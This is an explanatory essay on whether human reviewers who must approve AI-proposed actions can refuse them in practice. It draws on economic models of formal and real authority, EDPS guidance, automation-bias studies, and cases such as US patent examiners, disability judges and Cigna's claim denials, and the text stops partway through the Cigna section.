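# Reviewer Authority in the Oversight of AI: When a Human Can Refuse on Paper but Not in Practice

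## What a human reviewer does, and what authority means

In many organisations, an AI system prepares a decision and a person must approve it before it takes effect. Welfare offices work this way with benefit decisions, insurers with claims, and software companies with the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own by running code, sending messages or spending money. The person who approves or refuses is the reviewer. Reviewer authority is that person's power to refuse what the system proposes and have the refusal stand. A rule, a job description or a button on a screen can grant this power, but a reviewer may lose it in practice if there are far too many cases per hour or if a manager questions repeated disagreements with the software.

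Review is one form of human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when a risk calls for it. By "deliberate" they mean that somebody has to assign the job to particular people, train them and give them a place in the organisation. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

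### The review step

The AI system proposes an action, such as paying an invoice, deleting a file or rejecting a claim. The software holds the proposal and passes it to a reviewer (the referral). The reviewer examines it along with the evidence that the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and sets the reviewer's working conditions, has chosen to show on the screen. The reviewer then either approves the action, which lets it go ahead, or refuses it, which stops it. In some arrangements the reviewer can also override the system by replacing its proposal with a different decision, or pass a difficult case to a superior or a second person (escalation).

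"Refuse" always refers to the system's proposal. Where a system proposes to deny someone a benefit, the reviewer who refuses is rejecting the denial.

An agent may ask for approval before every step or once for a whole plan. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added a Plan Mode to its coding agent Claude Code so that users could approve a whole plan at once, because users who face dozens of prompts sometimes tune them out. The reviewer in a welfare office is an employee with a caseload, while the reviewer of an AI agent is often the same user who gave it the task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) is about this double role.

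In an invented example, a company's AI purchasing agent proposes 400 payments a day to a single reviewer. Eight of them, or 2%, are wrong, for example because the supplier has already been paid or the goods never arrived. The reviewer has 400 working minutes a day. Checking a payment carefully by comparing the order with the invoice takes 5 minutes, while glancing at it takes 10 seconds.

### Before, during and after

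No money moves until the payments reviewer clicks to approve the payment. The company could instead use monitoring, letting the agent pay on its own while somebody watches the payments go out and halts any that look odd. Or an auditor could go through last month's payments and try to recover the bad ones.

Review differs from monitoring in what happens if the person does nothing. The taxonomy in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) rests on roughly this test. Under review, an output takes effect only if the person endorses it, however routine the endorsement has become. Under monitoring, the system carries on by default, and the person can only correct it. The reviewer is usually called "in the loop" and the monitor "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds people "over the loop", who set objectives and look at aggregate results. It ranks control in the loop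 as the strongest and slowest, and finds that control over the loop copes with volume but catches harm to individuals late.

Auditing has the same weakness. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses auditing by sample in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). By the time an auditor finds a harmful decision, someone may already have suffered from it, and errors outside the sample may never be discovered.

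People move from one kind of oversight to another. Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets both trends as a switch from approving to watching, with no loss of attention. That may well be right, although Anthropic sells the product, and a count of interruptions leaves out the bad actions that nobody interrupted.

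A gate is useful only if the reviewer might refuse. On paper it looks like the safest of these arrangements because it blocks the action until the reviewer approves it, but according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a gate that people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

### Formal and real authority

The terms for this gap come from economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. They observe that shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board and often rubber-stamp what the divisions send them. Aghion and Tirole build a mathematical theory on this distinction, but the two definitions are enough to describe a reviewer.

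The payments reviewer has formal authority because company procedure requires approval for every payment. The reviewer also has real authority if, on an ordinary day, they can refuse a doubtful invoice and the payment is still on hold the next day.

Reviewers who cannot refuse in practice tend to rubber-stamp, that is, to approve without an examination that could have led to a refusal. Most such approvals do no damage because most of the proposals were fine anyway, which is one reason the practice can last for years. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, draws a similar distinction between ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, and substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. The framework treats the power to override as a formal right whose effect depends on conditions the right cannot guarantee, such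 as the institution's willingness to accept the consequences when somebody uses it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgment.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions that the person doing it must meet. The first is causal power, the power to make a relevant change to the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would help. The third is self-control, the ability to decide for any of the available courses of action and then follow through. The fourth is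 fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to everyone else's interests.

Requiring causal power already rules out what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the human's actions by default. But suppose the payments reviewer's refuse button works perfectly.

A reviewer lacks epistemic access if the screen shows the supplier and the amount but not the payment history, because a second bill for the same goods then looks like any other bill.

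A reviewer's self-control fails late in the afternoon, when hundreds of harmless payments have worn down their attention and they click before reading. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help losing focus.

A reviewer lacks fitting intentions if they also run the project that is waiting for the delivery and want this supplier paid today. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring case in which one person's duty to guard against unfairness conflicts with their duty to invite only the best candidates to interview.

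Fear of the boss has no obvious place in this scheme. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. By that distinction, a reviewer who would lose a bonus for refusing still has a real option, and so still has causal power. They discuss a similar problem under intentions: an overseer who must file a report after each override, and who expects to have no good explanation to put in it, may let the output stand. The employer created this obstacle, but it is classed as a fault in the reviewer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues do not blame the reviewer for this, and they count job design, conflicting roles and time pressure among the environmental influences. But a deployer who uses the four conditions as a checklist for individual reviewers could easily miss the source of the problem. If a manager reverses every refusal the same afternoon, however,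 the button is a pseudo-option and the reviewer has also lost causal power.

The conditions are also deliberately vague. How much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much effectiveness each setting requires.

### The EDPS list of false assumptions

The September 2025 EDPS paper adopts the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues but replaces "self-control" with "agency", explaining that the operator must be able to override the decision when appropriate. It adds that the individual operator should not bear sole responsibility for meeting the conditions.

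Most of the paper's first half is a list of twelve assumptions about oversight that the EDPS considers wrong or too optimistic. Two concern the technology, such as the assumption that a system will hand control to a human when a case is unusual. Seven concern how people and systems work together, and three concern human behaviour, such as the belief that operators know what to do. The assumption that matters most for reviewers, that human operators have the authority to decide, is one of the seven. The EDPS gives two reasons why they may not have it. Operators may fear the consequences of an override, particularly if the system's recommendation later turns out to have been correct, or they may feel unqualified to challenge a system that works on complex, specialised data.

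The EDPS could have chosen a better example under that heading. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. That criticism is true and damning, but such a group also lacks formal authority, so the case does not show how a formal right to decide can fail in practice.

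A Polish case fits much better, though the EDPS files it under a different assumption, about the tools for overriding. From 2014 to 2019, public job centres in Poland used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Client advisers had the formal right to override the category, but they had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do it, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up. The EDPS files Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent out welfare debt notices from 2016 to 2019, under a third assumption, about fitting intentions. By the EDPS's account, performance targets rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy. The same problem appears under three headings, perhaps because people rarely look at authority as a subject of its own.

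The EDPS works from cases and does not count how often each assumption fails. Its list is good evidence that reviewers can lack the authority the organisation chart gives them, but it does not show how common this is.

### The reviewer who believes and the reviewer who doubts

The EDPS's two reasons apply to two different kinds of reviewer, who could both approve the same wrong payment. The first has watched the agent get everything right all week, so they assume the mismatch on the invoice is a clerical quirk and approve the payment. The second sees the mismatch and thinks the payment is wrong, but approves it because they remember the meeting that followed the last refusal.

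The first reviewer shows automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The second reviewer has not discounted any information but lacks real authority.

The term is sometimes used more loosely. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that it covers a tendency to believe computers or to follow their advice, and mentions that people may follow the advice to reduce their own responsibility. A person who follows advice for that reason may not believe it.

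A reviewer's belief in an AI system can do harm even without pressure to agree with it. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment from the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Presumably no participant's career depended on agreeing with the software, so the natural explanation is that they deferred to it because they believed it was right.

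The believer and the doubter need different remedies. For the believer, the deployer has to change what the reviewer thinks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends making reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's. The EDPS suggests showing how confident the system is and training people on cases in which it failed. None of this helps the doubter, who already knows that the payment is wrong. The doubter needs enough time, a manager who accepts refusals, and an employer who, in the EDPS's terms, gives operators no reason to fear implicit or explicit consequences for overriding the system. Those changes do little for the believer, who sees no reason to refuse.

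A deployer cannot tell from approval records which of the two reviewers it employs, because both leave the same entry, with a payment, a time and an approval. Kasneci and Kasneci caution that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be good or the review may be ceremonial. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. Officers might agree that often because the system is excellent, because they trust it too much, or because they do not dare to depart from it.

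Researchers who measure automation bias partly address this problem by recording more than the final decision. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, counts the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. This method requires a record of the reviewer's judgment from before they saw the system's output, which ordinary approval logs don't include. In an office, even that record would not show whether a reviewer switched out of fear or because the system persuaded them. Somebody would also have to ask what the reviewer still thought when they clicked "approve", in a way that made it safe to answer.

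## Two models of how a power to refuse becomes empty

The reviewer who trusts the software and the one who doubts it but approves anyway may both be acting sensibly. Economists have a well-known model of people who accept proposals because they know too little to do better. A few lines of algebra are enough to model people who accept them because refusing would leave them worse off.

### The information model

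Aghion and Tirole imagine a principal, who has the right to decide, and a subordinate, who looks for projects to recommend. The possible projects look identical until somebody investigates, and at least one of them is bad enough that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. Each party investigates separately, and either learns what every project would bring or learns nothing. The model needs these symbols:

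- E is the probability that the principal becomes informed, and g(E) is what the effort costs the principal.
- e is the probability that the subordinate becomes informed, and h(e) is the cost of that effort.
- V is the profit from the principal's favourite project. (Aghion and Tirole write B, but the cost model below uses that letter for something else.)
- b is the subordinate's private benefit from the subordinate's own favourite, such as easier work or better career prospects.
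- α is the fraction of V that the principal can expect if the subordinate's favourite goes ahead, and β is the fraction of b that the subordinate can expect from the principal's favourite. Both are above 0 and at most 1, and they measure how far the two parties want the same thing.

The payoffs are then:

Principal: E·V + (1 − E)·e·α·V − g(E)

Subordinate: E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − h(e)

With probability E the principal is informed and picks their own favourite project, whatever the subordinate recommended. Otherwise, if the subordinate is informed, the principal accepts the recommendation and gets αV on average. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead and both get zero, less the cost of their efforts.

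An uninformed principal could still overrule the subordinate, but it would be foolish. The recommendation is worth αV, which is more than nothing, and choosing another project risks choosing the disastrous one. So the principal rubber-stamps the recommendation and the subordinate has real authority, even though neither of them is biased or afraid.

The principal investigates until the burden of a little more effort equals its benefit, (1 − αe)V. Suppose the principal is the payments reviewer and the subordinate is the purchasing agent. The agent always has a proposal, so e is 1, and 98% of its payments are right, so α is 0.98 if a wrong payment is worth nothing. Knowing more is then worth only 2% of V. If one payment in five were wrong, knowing more would be worth 20% of V. As the agent improves, the reviewer has less reason to investigate, and real authority passes to the agent without any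 change in company procedure.

### Where the comparison strains

An AI system has no obvious counterpart to b, the private benefit. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes more generally that principal-agent theory assumes agents who pursue their own utility under a contract, and fits AI agents only imperfectly. This matters because much of Aghion and Tirole's paper is about motivation. Their subordinate works less hard when the principal interferes more, so the principal has to trade control against initiative. The purchasing agent will presumably prepare tomorrow's payments just as thoroughly no matter how many the reviewer refused today.

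The reviewer is not really a principal either, because the company loses the money when a wrong payment goes out and the reviewer's salary stays the same.

Most reviewers also can't choose between projects and can only approve or refuse the one in front of them. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) analyses a variant closer to this. The principal investigates only the idea the subordinate brings, and approves it by default if the investigation turns up nothing. The gain from investigating is the expected loss it prevents from bad ideas. If a wrong payment costs the company 100 and 2% of payments are wrong, knowing for certain whether a payment is wrong is worth 2 per payment to the company.

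The default of approval depends on what the unknown proposals are worth on average, and Aghion and Tirole say in a footnote that their result changes if some of the subordinate's proposals would do the principal real harm. In that case, a principal who knows nothing can still use the right to decide by withholding approval until the subordinate shows evidence that rules out the harmful project. This works only if the principal can verify the evidence. A payments reviewer with no time to investigate could do the same by refusing any payment that arrives without a signed delivery note. Requiring evidence before approval is probably the paper's most useful idea for somebody designing a review step.

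However, somebody has to decide what evidence reaches the screen. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI advice, and warns that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still sign off.

### What hands real authority to a subordinate

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority while the principal keeps the formal right to decide, including overload. When a principal supervises many subordinates, attending to any one of them becomes harder, and E falls. They conclude that a firm should overload its managers to some extent, taking on more subordinates than would be profitable if everyone's behaviour stayed the same. Subordinates who know their boss is too busy to interfere much put more effort into finding good projects. An AI agent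 needs no such encouragement, so a company that overloads its reviewers loses control without gaining initiative.

Urgency has a similar effect. In this part of the paper, the principal investigates only after the proposal arrives, while the product's selling life is running out. The shorter that life, the sooner the principal gives up and approves. If the parties' interests are close enough, the principal approves without investigating at all. Aghion and Tirole mention that company directors and external members of thesis juries usually have to accept what they are given if they wait for the documents before getting involved. Reviewers of AI proposals nearly always get involved this late too.

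Their abstract also lists lenient rules, but the paper has no section on them. The closest arrangement it covers is contingent delegation, in which the subordinate may start a project without permission and the principal can stop it later at a cost. The principal then stops the project only when the loss from letting it continue is larger than that cost. By the same reasoning, a reviewer whose refusals take a lot of work will refuse only in the worst cases.

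A principal may also hold back to build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because the principal knows a different project would be better but lets the matter go. The purchasing agent won't notice this restraint, but the colleagues waiting for their deliveries will.

Good performance measurement also increases the subordinate's authority. If the principal can tie pay to profit, the subordinate's recommendations improve and the principal has less reason to check them. The paper's example is General Electric in the 1980s, where head office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and focused on aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. A company with a good accuracy score for its AI agent may likewise check the agent's work less, which is reasonable as long as the score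 covers the errors that matter.

Adding superiors can increase or reduce scrutiny. If several superiors share the profit equally, each gains less from investigating and hopes that another will do it. Suppose the cost of effort is quadratic and a single reviewer would learn the truth about half the proposals. Two reviewers who split the benefit would each learn it about 20% of the time, and at least one of them would know in only 36% of cases, so the second reviewer would reduce scrutiny. If the cost of effort rises steeply enough, however, two reviewers who each check a little will find more than one who checks a lot. Superiors with different aims may also veto more proposals, or a clever subordinate may play them off against each other.

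### How a better AI can make the human worse

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, move the human into the subordinate's place, which suits an employed reviewer better. Their principal is the organisation, and it chooses whether the human or the AI has the final say. E is now the probability that the AI learns what the projects are worth, which takes it no effort, and e is the probability that the human does. If the human has the final say, the payoffs are:

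Organisation: e·α·V + (1 − e)·E·V

H: e·b + (1 − e)·E·β·b − g(e)

An informed human picks their own favourite option, and an uninformed one accepts the AI's recommendation. The human keeps working until the burden of slightly more effort reaches (1 − Eβ)b, so effort falls as the AI gets better. If the AI has the final say, this limit is (1 − E)b, which is lower unless β is 1. Formal authority motivates people in this model, but a capable AI weakens the effect. Athey and colleagues call the danger falling "asleep at the wheel".

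This can leave the organisation worse off than it would be with no AI. Athey and colleagues work through a case with a quadratic effort cost and b equal to 1. If we also set α and β to 0.8 and V to 100, the organisation gets 80 with no AI. With an AI that finds the best project 40% of the time, the human's effort drops from 1 to 0.68 and the organisation gets only about 67. It gets 80 again once the AI succeeds 80% of the time, and would get 96 with a perfect AI.

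The example overstates the human's ability by assuming that, without AI, they would learn everything about every project. Athey and colleagues also show that a better AI always helps if the human's aims are far enough from the organisation's, or if the human's effort responds only weakly. If neither condition holds, they conclude that an organisation might deliberately choose a less reliable AI, or even an "antagonistic" one whose recommendations the human dislikes enough to keep making an effort.

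Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested the prediction on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Some had advice from an AI that was right 85% of the time and others from one that was right 75% of the time, and the recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. Those with the weaker AI spent more time on each application and judged more accurately.

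The result on accuracy is fragile. Collins (2024) calculates from the published regressions in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters made the right interview decision 75.4% of the time with the weaker AI, 74.4% with the stronger one, and 72.3% with no AI. The difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant only on a measure that also counted the recruiters' confidence. Collins adds that recruiters with the stronger AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it.

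*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found, in an online fact-checking experiment, that people made less effort when the AI was confident. The loss from this was too small to cancel the benefit of the AI's information. So there is decent evidence that good AI makes people check less, but much weaker evidence that this makes the combined result worse.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that paying reviewers to restore their lost attention becomes very expensive if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work. When errors are rare, a person who copies the AI's answer is almost always right and earns nearly as much as a careful checker. If bonuses rise in proportion to accuracy, the minimum pay that sustains a given effort grows tenfold when the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. More elaborate accuracy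 bonuses only slow this growth. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by planting test cases with known errors and paying people for catching them, because the organisation then controls how often there is an error to find.

### The cost model

The second model is an illustration with invented numbers. The reviewer has already examined the proposed action and thinks it wrong with probability p. Three things matter to the reviewer personally, all in the same units:

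- B is the gain from stopping a wrong action, such as credit for catching a fraud.
- F is the penalty for stopping a right one, such as blame for a late delivery.
- C is the extra work of refusing compared with approving, whoever turns out to be right.

Approving counts as zero. Refusing brings B with probability p and costs F with probability 1 − p, and it costs C either way. It pays when

pB > (1 − p)F + C

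Moving the terms with p to the left gives p(B + F) > F + C, so the reviewer refuses only if

p > (F + C) / (B + F)

The right-hand side is the refusal threshold. With B = 5, F = 3 and C = 1, it is 4/8, or 50%. This reviewer approves any action that seems more likely right than wrong.

Now suppose that the organisation loses 100 from a wrong action and 2 from a needless stop. It should want a refusal whenever 100p is more than 2(1 − p), which is when p is above 2/102, or about 2%. Between 2% and 50%, the reviewer approves actions that the organisation would want stopped, despite seeing the problem and having a working button. At a 30% chance of error, for instance, the organisation loses 30 on average if the reviewer approves and 1.4 if the reviewer refuses, but refusing leaves the reviewer 1.6 worse off.

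| Situation | B | F | C | Refusal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Double the gain from a good catch | 10 | 3 | 1 | 31% |
| No extra work | 5 | 3 | 0 | 37.5% |
| No penalty for a needless stop | 5 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| Very heavy penalty, no extra work | 5 | 45 | 0 | 90% |
| Extra work as large as the gain | 5 | 3 | 5 | 100% |

A penalty for needless stops (F) makes reviewers keep quiet about their doubts, but however large it gets, a reviewer who is certain of an error will still refuse, because they do not expect to be penalized. The extra work of refusing (C) is required for correct refusals too, so once C is at least as large as B, the threshold reaches 100% and the reviewer never refuses, even when the error is obvious.

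Rewards alone are a poor remedy. If F and C stay the same, B would have to rise from 5 to 201 to bring the threshold down from 50% to the organisation's 2%. Cutting F and C is more promising, but if an organisation cut both to zero, its reviewer would refuse at the slightest doubt, which is also wrong when needless stops do some harm.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive a threshold of the same form. They model a person, such as a judge, who chooses between a safe and a risky option after an algorithm recommends one. In their main version, the person suffers an extra loss only for mistakes made against the recommendation, so someone who is certain of the right choice still makes it. In an extension, every departure from the recommendation carries a fixed penalty, and people may then follow advice they know to be wrong.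 McLaughlin and Spiess find this extension less realistic for the behaviour they mainly study, but think it fits a designer who penalizes deviation whatever the outcome. A deployer who demands a written report for every refusal imposes such a penalty.

They also show that when defying a recommendation has such personal consequences, the recommendation can be worse than none, because the person stops acting on what only they know. One remedy they propose is for the algorithm to make no recommendation when it is uncertain, so the person has none to defy.

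Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied real decisions by bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges bearing less of the blame for a bad outcome when they follow the algorithm. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody directly observed the judges' fear of blame.

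Personal consequences can also push people towards refusing. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models workers whose evaluators mark them down for visibly relying on AI. These workers keep some of their own answers even though they think the AI's would be better.

In the cost model, this makes C negative. If C is −1 and the other numbers are unchanged, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%.

### What the models leave out

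In the information model, an informed principal overrules the subordinate immediately and loses nothing by it, so the model leaves out the doubter. The cost model has the opposite gap, because it takes p as given and leaves out the work of arriving at it.

The gaps matter because each problem makes the other worse. Suppose a full check would reveal with certainty whether a payment is wrong. With 2% of payments wrong, B at 5 and C at 1, the check is worth 2% of 4, or 0.08, to the reviewer. It is worthwhile only if it takes less than 8% of the effort of a single refusal. If C is as large as B, the check is worth nothing, because the reviewer would approve the payment regardless of the result. A reviewer who has learned that refusing isn't worthwhile may therefore stop checking, and eventually stop having doubts about payments at all.

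Neither model accounts for managers who reverse refusals. If managers reverse half of the refusals and the reviewer gets no credit for those, B is effectively 2.5, and the threshold in the starting case rises from 50% to 73%. The cost model also treats each case separately, although a reviewer who has refused three times this week may expect more trouble for a fourth refusal.

The largest omission is professional conscience. Many reviewers would refuse a wrongful benefit cut because it is wrong, even if refusing left them somewhat worse off. The cost model can include this motive by adding to B the value they place on preventing the harm. If that value is 20 for the payments reviewer, the threshold drops from 50% to about 14%. With C at 6 and B at 5, the reviewer would otherwise never refuse, but adding 20 to B lowers the threshold to about 32%. An organisation that relies on conscience leaves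 its most scrupulous employees to bear the personal consequences of refusing under its procedures.

Conscience helps less with the information problem, because a reviewer cannot object to something they have not noticed. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, advises managers that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when an AI rarely fails. That advice comes from a theory about pay, and the summary does not measure how much norms help. A conscientious reviewer with enough time may well read the four-hundredth invoice as carefully as the first.

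## Throughput targets and the time left to judge

The payments reviewer has 400 payments to check in 400 working minutes, an average of one minute each, but a careful check takes five. A throughput target is a required number of cases per hour, day or year, or a maximum time per case. Whoever sets the target also determines how many cases a reviewer can examine properly, even if they were thinking only about volume.

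### How many payments the reviewer can check

Suppose the reviewer has to open every payment, glances at most of them for 10 seconds each, and spends whatever time is left on careful checks. If c is the number of careful checks, the day is full when

5c + (400 − c)/6 = 400

because 10 seconds is a sixth of a minute. This gives a c of about 69. Suppose also that a careful check always reveals a wrong payment, that a glance never does, and that the careful checks fall at random. The reviewer then checks 17% of the payments and catches 17% of the wrong ones, or about 1.4 of the 8. The other 6.6 go out with the reviewer's approval.

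If the company doubles the target to 800 and the error rate stays at 2%, there are 16 wrong payments a day. Glances take up more of the day, so careful checks fall to about 55 and the share of wrong payments caught drops to 7%. The number that get through more than doubles, from 6.6 to 14.9. At 2,400 payments a day, glances fill all 400 minutes and leave no time for careful checks.

The share depends only on the average time per payment:

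share checked = (average time − glance) / (careful check − glance)

At 60 seconds per payment, this is 50/290, or 17%. A deployer could run this calculation before setting a target. To check every payment carefully, the company would need to set the target at 80 a day or have five reviewers.

The assumption that checks fall at random is probably too pessimistic. Suppose 60 of the 400 payments carry a visible warning sign, such as a supplier's new bank account, and 6 of the 8 wrong payments are among those 60. If the reviewer glances at everything first, that leaves time for about 67 careful checks, enough for all 60 suspicious payments and a few others. The reviewer then catches 6 wrong payments instead of 1.4. At 800 payments a day, 120 carry the sign and the reviewer has time to check only 53 of them carefully.

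| Payments a day | Average time each | Wrong payments | Caught, random checks | Caught, suspicious ones first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 minutes | 1.6 | 1.6 (100%) | 1.6 (100%) |
| 400 | 1 minute | 8 | 1.4 (17%) | 6.0 (75%) |
| 800 | 30 seconds | 16 | 1.1 (7%) | 5.3 (33%) |
| 2,400 | 10 seconds | 48 | 0 | 0 |

Picking the right cases helps the payments reviewer far more than a little extra time would. But it catches almost none of the wrong payments that look ordinary, and it works only if the warning signs appear on the screen. At 2,400 payments a day, the reviewer still sees the signs but has no time to follow them up, so the workload alone leads the reviewer to approve payments they doubt.

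A real reviewer would do worse than the table late in the day, since people who approve one action after another get tired. Cases also differ in how long they take to judge. The EDPS points out that confirming a photo shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offence. A single time limit could give reviewers plenty of time for the first task but far too little for the second.

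### Patent examiners who lose time when promoted

The best evidence that less time changes decisions comes from the US Patent Office, where people review applications written by other people. An examiner must give legal grounds to refuse an application. If the examiner runs out of time before finding any, the law requires a grant, much as the hurried payments reviewer ends up approving.

The Patent Office allots each application a certain number of hours and enforces this through a quota that it monitors every two weeks. Senior examiners get fewer hours. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner at GS-7, a junior grade on the US civil service pay scale, gets 45.1 hours, and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. For the simplest tools, examiners at those grades get 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

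In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed the same examiners through their promotions. Comparing junior with senior examiners would prove little, because those who stay for years may have been more lenient from the start. The study used more than a million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors assign applications mostly at random within a technical field, so a promoted examiner should not suddenly receive better inventions.

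Examiners' grant rates rose with every promotion. At GS-14, examiners granted 18.6 percentage points more of their applications than they themselves had at GS-7. The difference was 10.3 points when Frakes and Wasserman separately accounted for years of experience. Both differences are large, given that the office granted 68% of applications over the whole period.

Promotion changes more than an examiner's hours, so Frakes and Wasserman consider several other explanations for the jump in grant rates. The rates rose sharply at promotion and then drifted down, whereas they would have risen gradually between promotions if examiners simply grew more lenient with age. After nine years at GS-14, they were more than 5 points below where they had been on reaching that grade. Pay rises within a grade, which don't change the hours, did not have the same effect as promotions. The office also doesn't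 seem to favour lenient examiners for promotion, since those who rose fastest tended to grant less.

Supervision is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The last two promotions also let examiners sign off more of their work without a senior colleague. Grants rose at the earlier promotions too, when the formal sign-off rules stayed the same, but Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks. They reply that rejections for obviousness fell most, and that these take the most time because the examiner has to piece together earlier documents to show that the invention was an obvious step. They think an examiner who was merely slacking would have had no reason to cut back on those in particular. The argument is fair but not conclusive, because a slacking examiner might well drop the hardest work first.

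Granting more patents does not necessarily mean making more mistakes, so Frakes and Wasserman checked quality using about 172,000 US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan. The patent offices there have similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to win approval from both foreign offices than those granted at GS-7. Foreign decisions are only a rough guide to whether a US patent is valid, but the result is consistent with the extra grants being weaker.

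Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner. Even the most hurried examiners in their examples had about ten hours per application, so a target can evidently distort decisions even when reviewers have hours to make each one.

### The disability judges' lawsuit

Administrative law judges at the US Social Security Administration decide disputed claims for disability benefits. In October 2007 the agency asked each judge to issue 500 to 700 decisions a year to reduce a backlog. At the time, 56% were deciding fewer than 500. Their union sued in 2013, arguing that this "goal" was really a quota, enforced through formal and informal discipline, and that it violated the judges' legal right to decide independently. According to Ohlemacher (2013) in *Judges sue Social Security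 over case 'quotas'*, the target came to more than two cases per working day, which leaves less than four hours for each case.

The union argued that a quota pushes judges towards awarding benefits because denials take longer to write. A claimant can take a denial to court, so the judge has to write it to withstand an appeal, but nobody appeals an award. The reasoning is plausible, but the district court dismissed the lawsuit for lack of jurisdiction without hearing evidence on it.

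The appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. In the court's opinion in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin*, Posner (2015) mentions evidence that the judges who decide the most cases also award benefits more often. This fits the union's theory, but it could also mean that lenient judges happen to work faster. Nobody in the case had followed the same judges before and after a change in workload, as Frakes and Wasserman did with examiners.

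Posner accepted for the sake of argument that the quota lowered the quality of decisions. He compared the judges to a worker who debones chickens on a conveyor belt. If the belt speeds up, the worker leaves more bits of bone in the chicken, but nobody would say that the employer had interfered with the worker's independence. The law protected the judges from an agency that set a quota to get more awards, but not from one that wanted faster decisions and got more awards unintentionally.

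Posner did allow that in an extreme case, such as limiting every hearing to 15 minutes for the sake of efficiency, the agency might violate the claimants' right to a fair procedure. Judge Ripple, who agreed with the outcome, wrote separately that well-meaning managers can still seriously damage a judge's work. The agency's judges have their independence written into a statute, which gives them stronger formal authority than almost any reviewer of an AI system, but even they could not use that authority to challenge their workload.

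### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Lack of time pushed the patent examiners, and perhaps the judges, towards granting what the applicant asked for, but at the health insurer Cigna the quick option was a denial. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the company's PxDx process, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Its software compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the diagnosis on the claim isn't on that list, the software proposes a denial and a Cigna doctor signs it.

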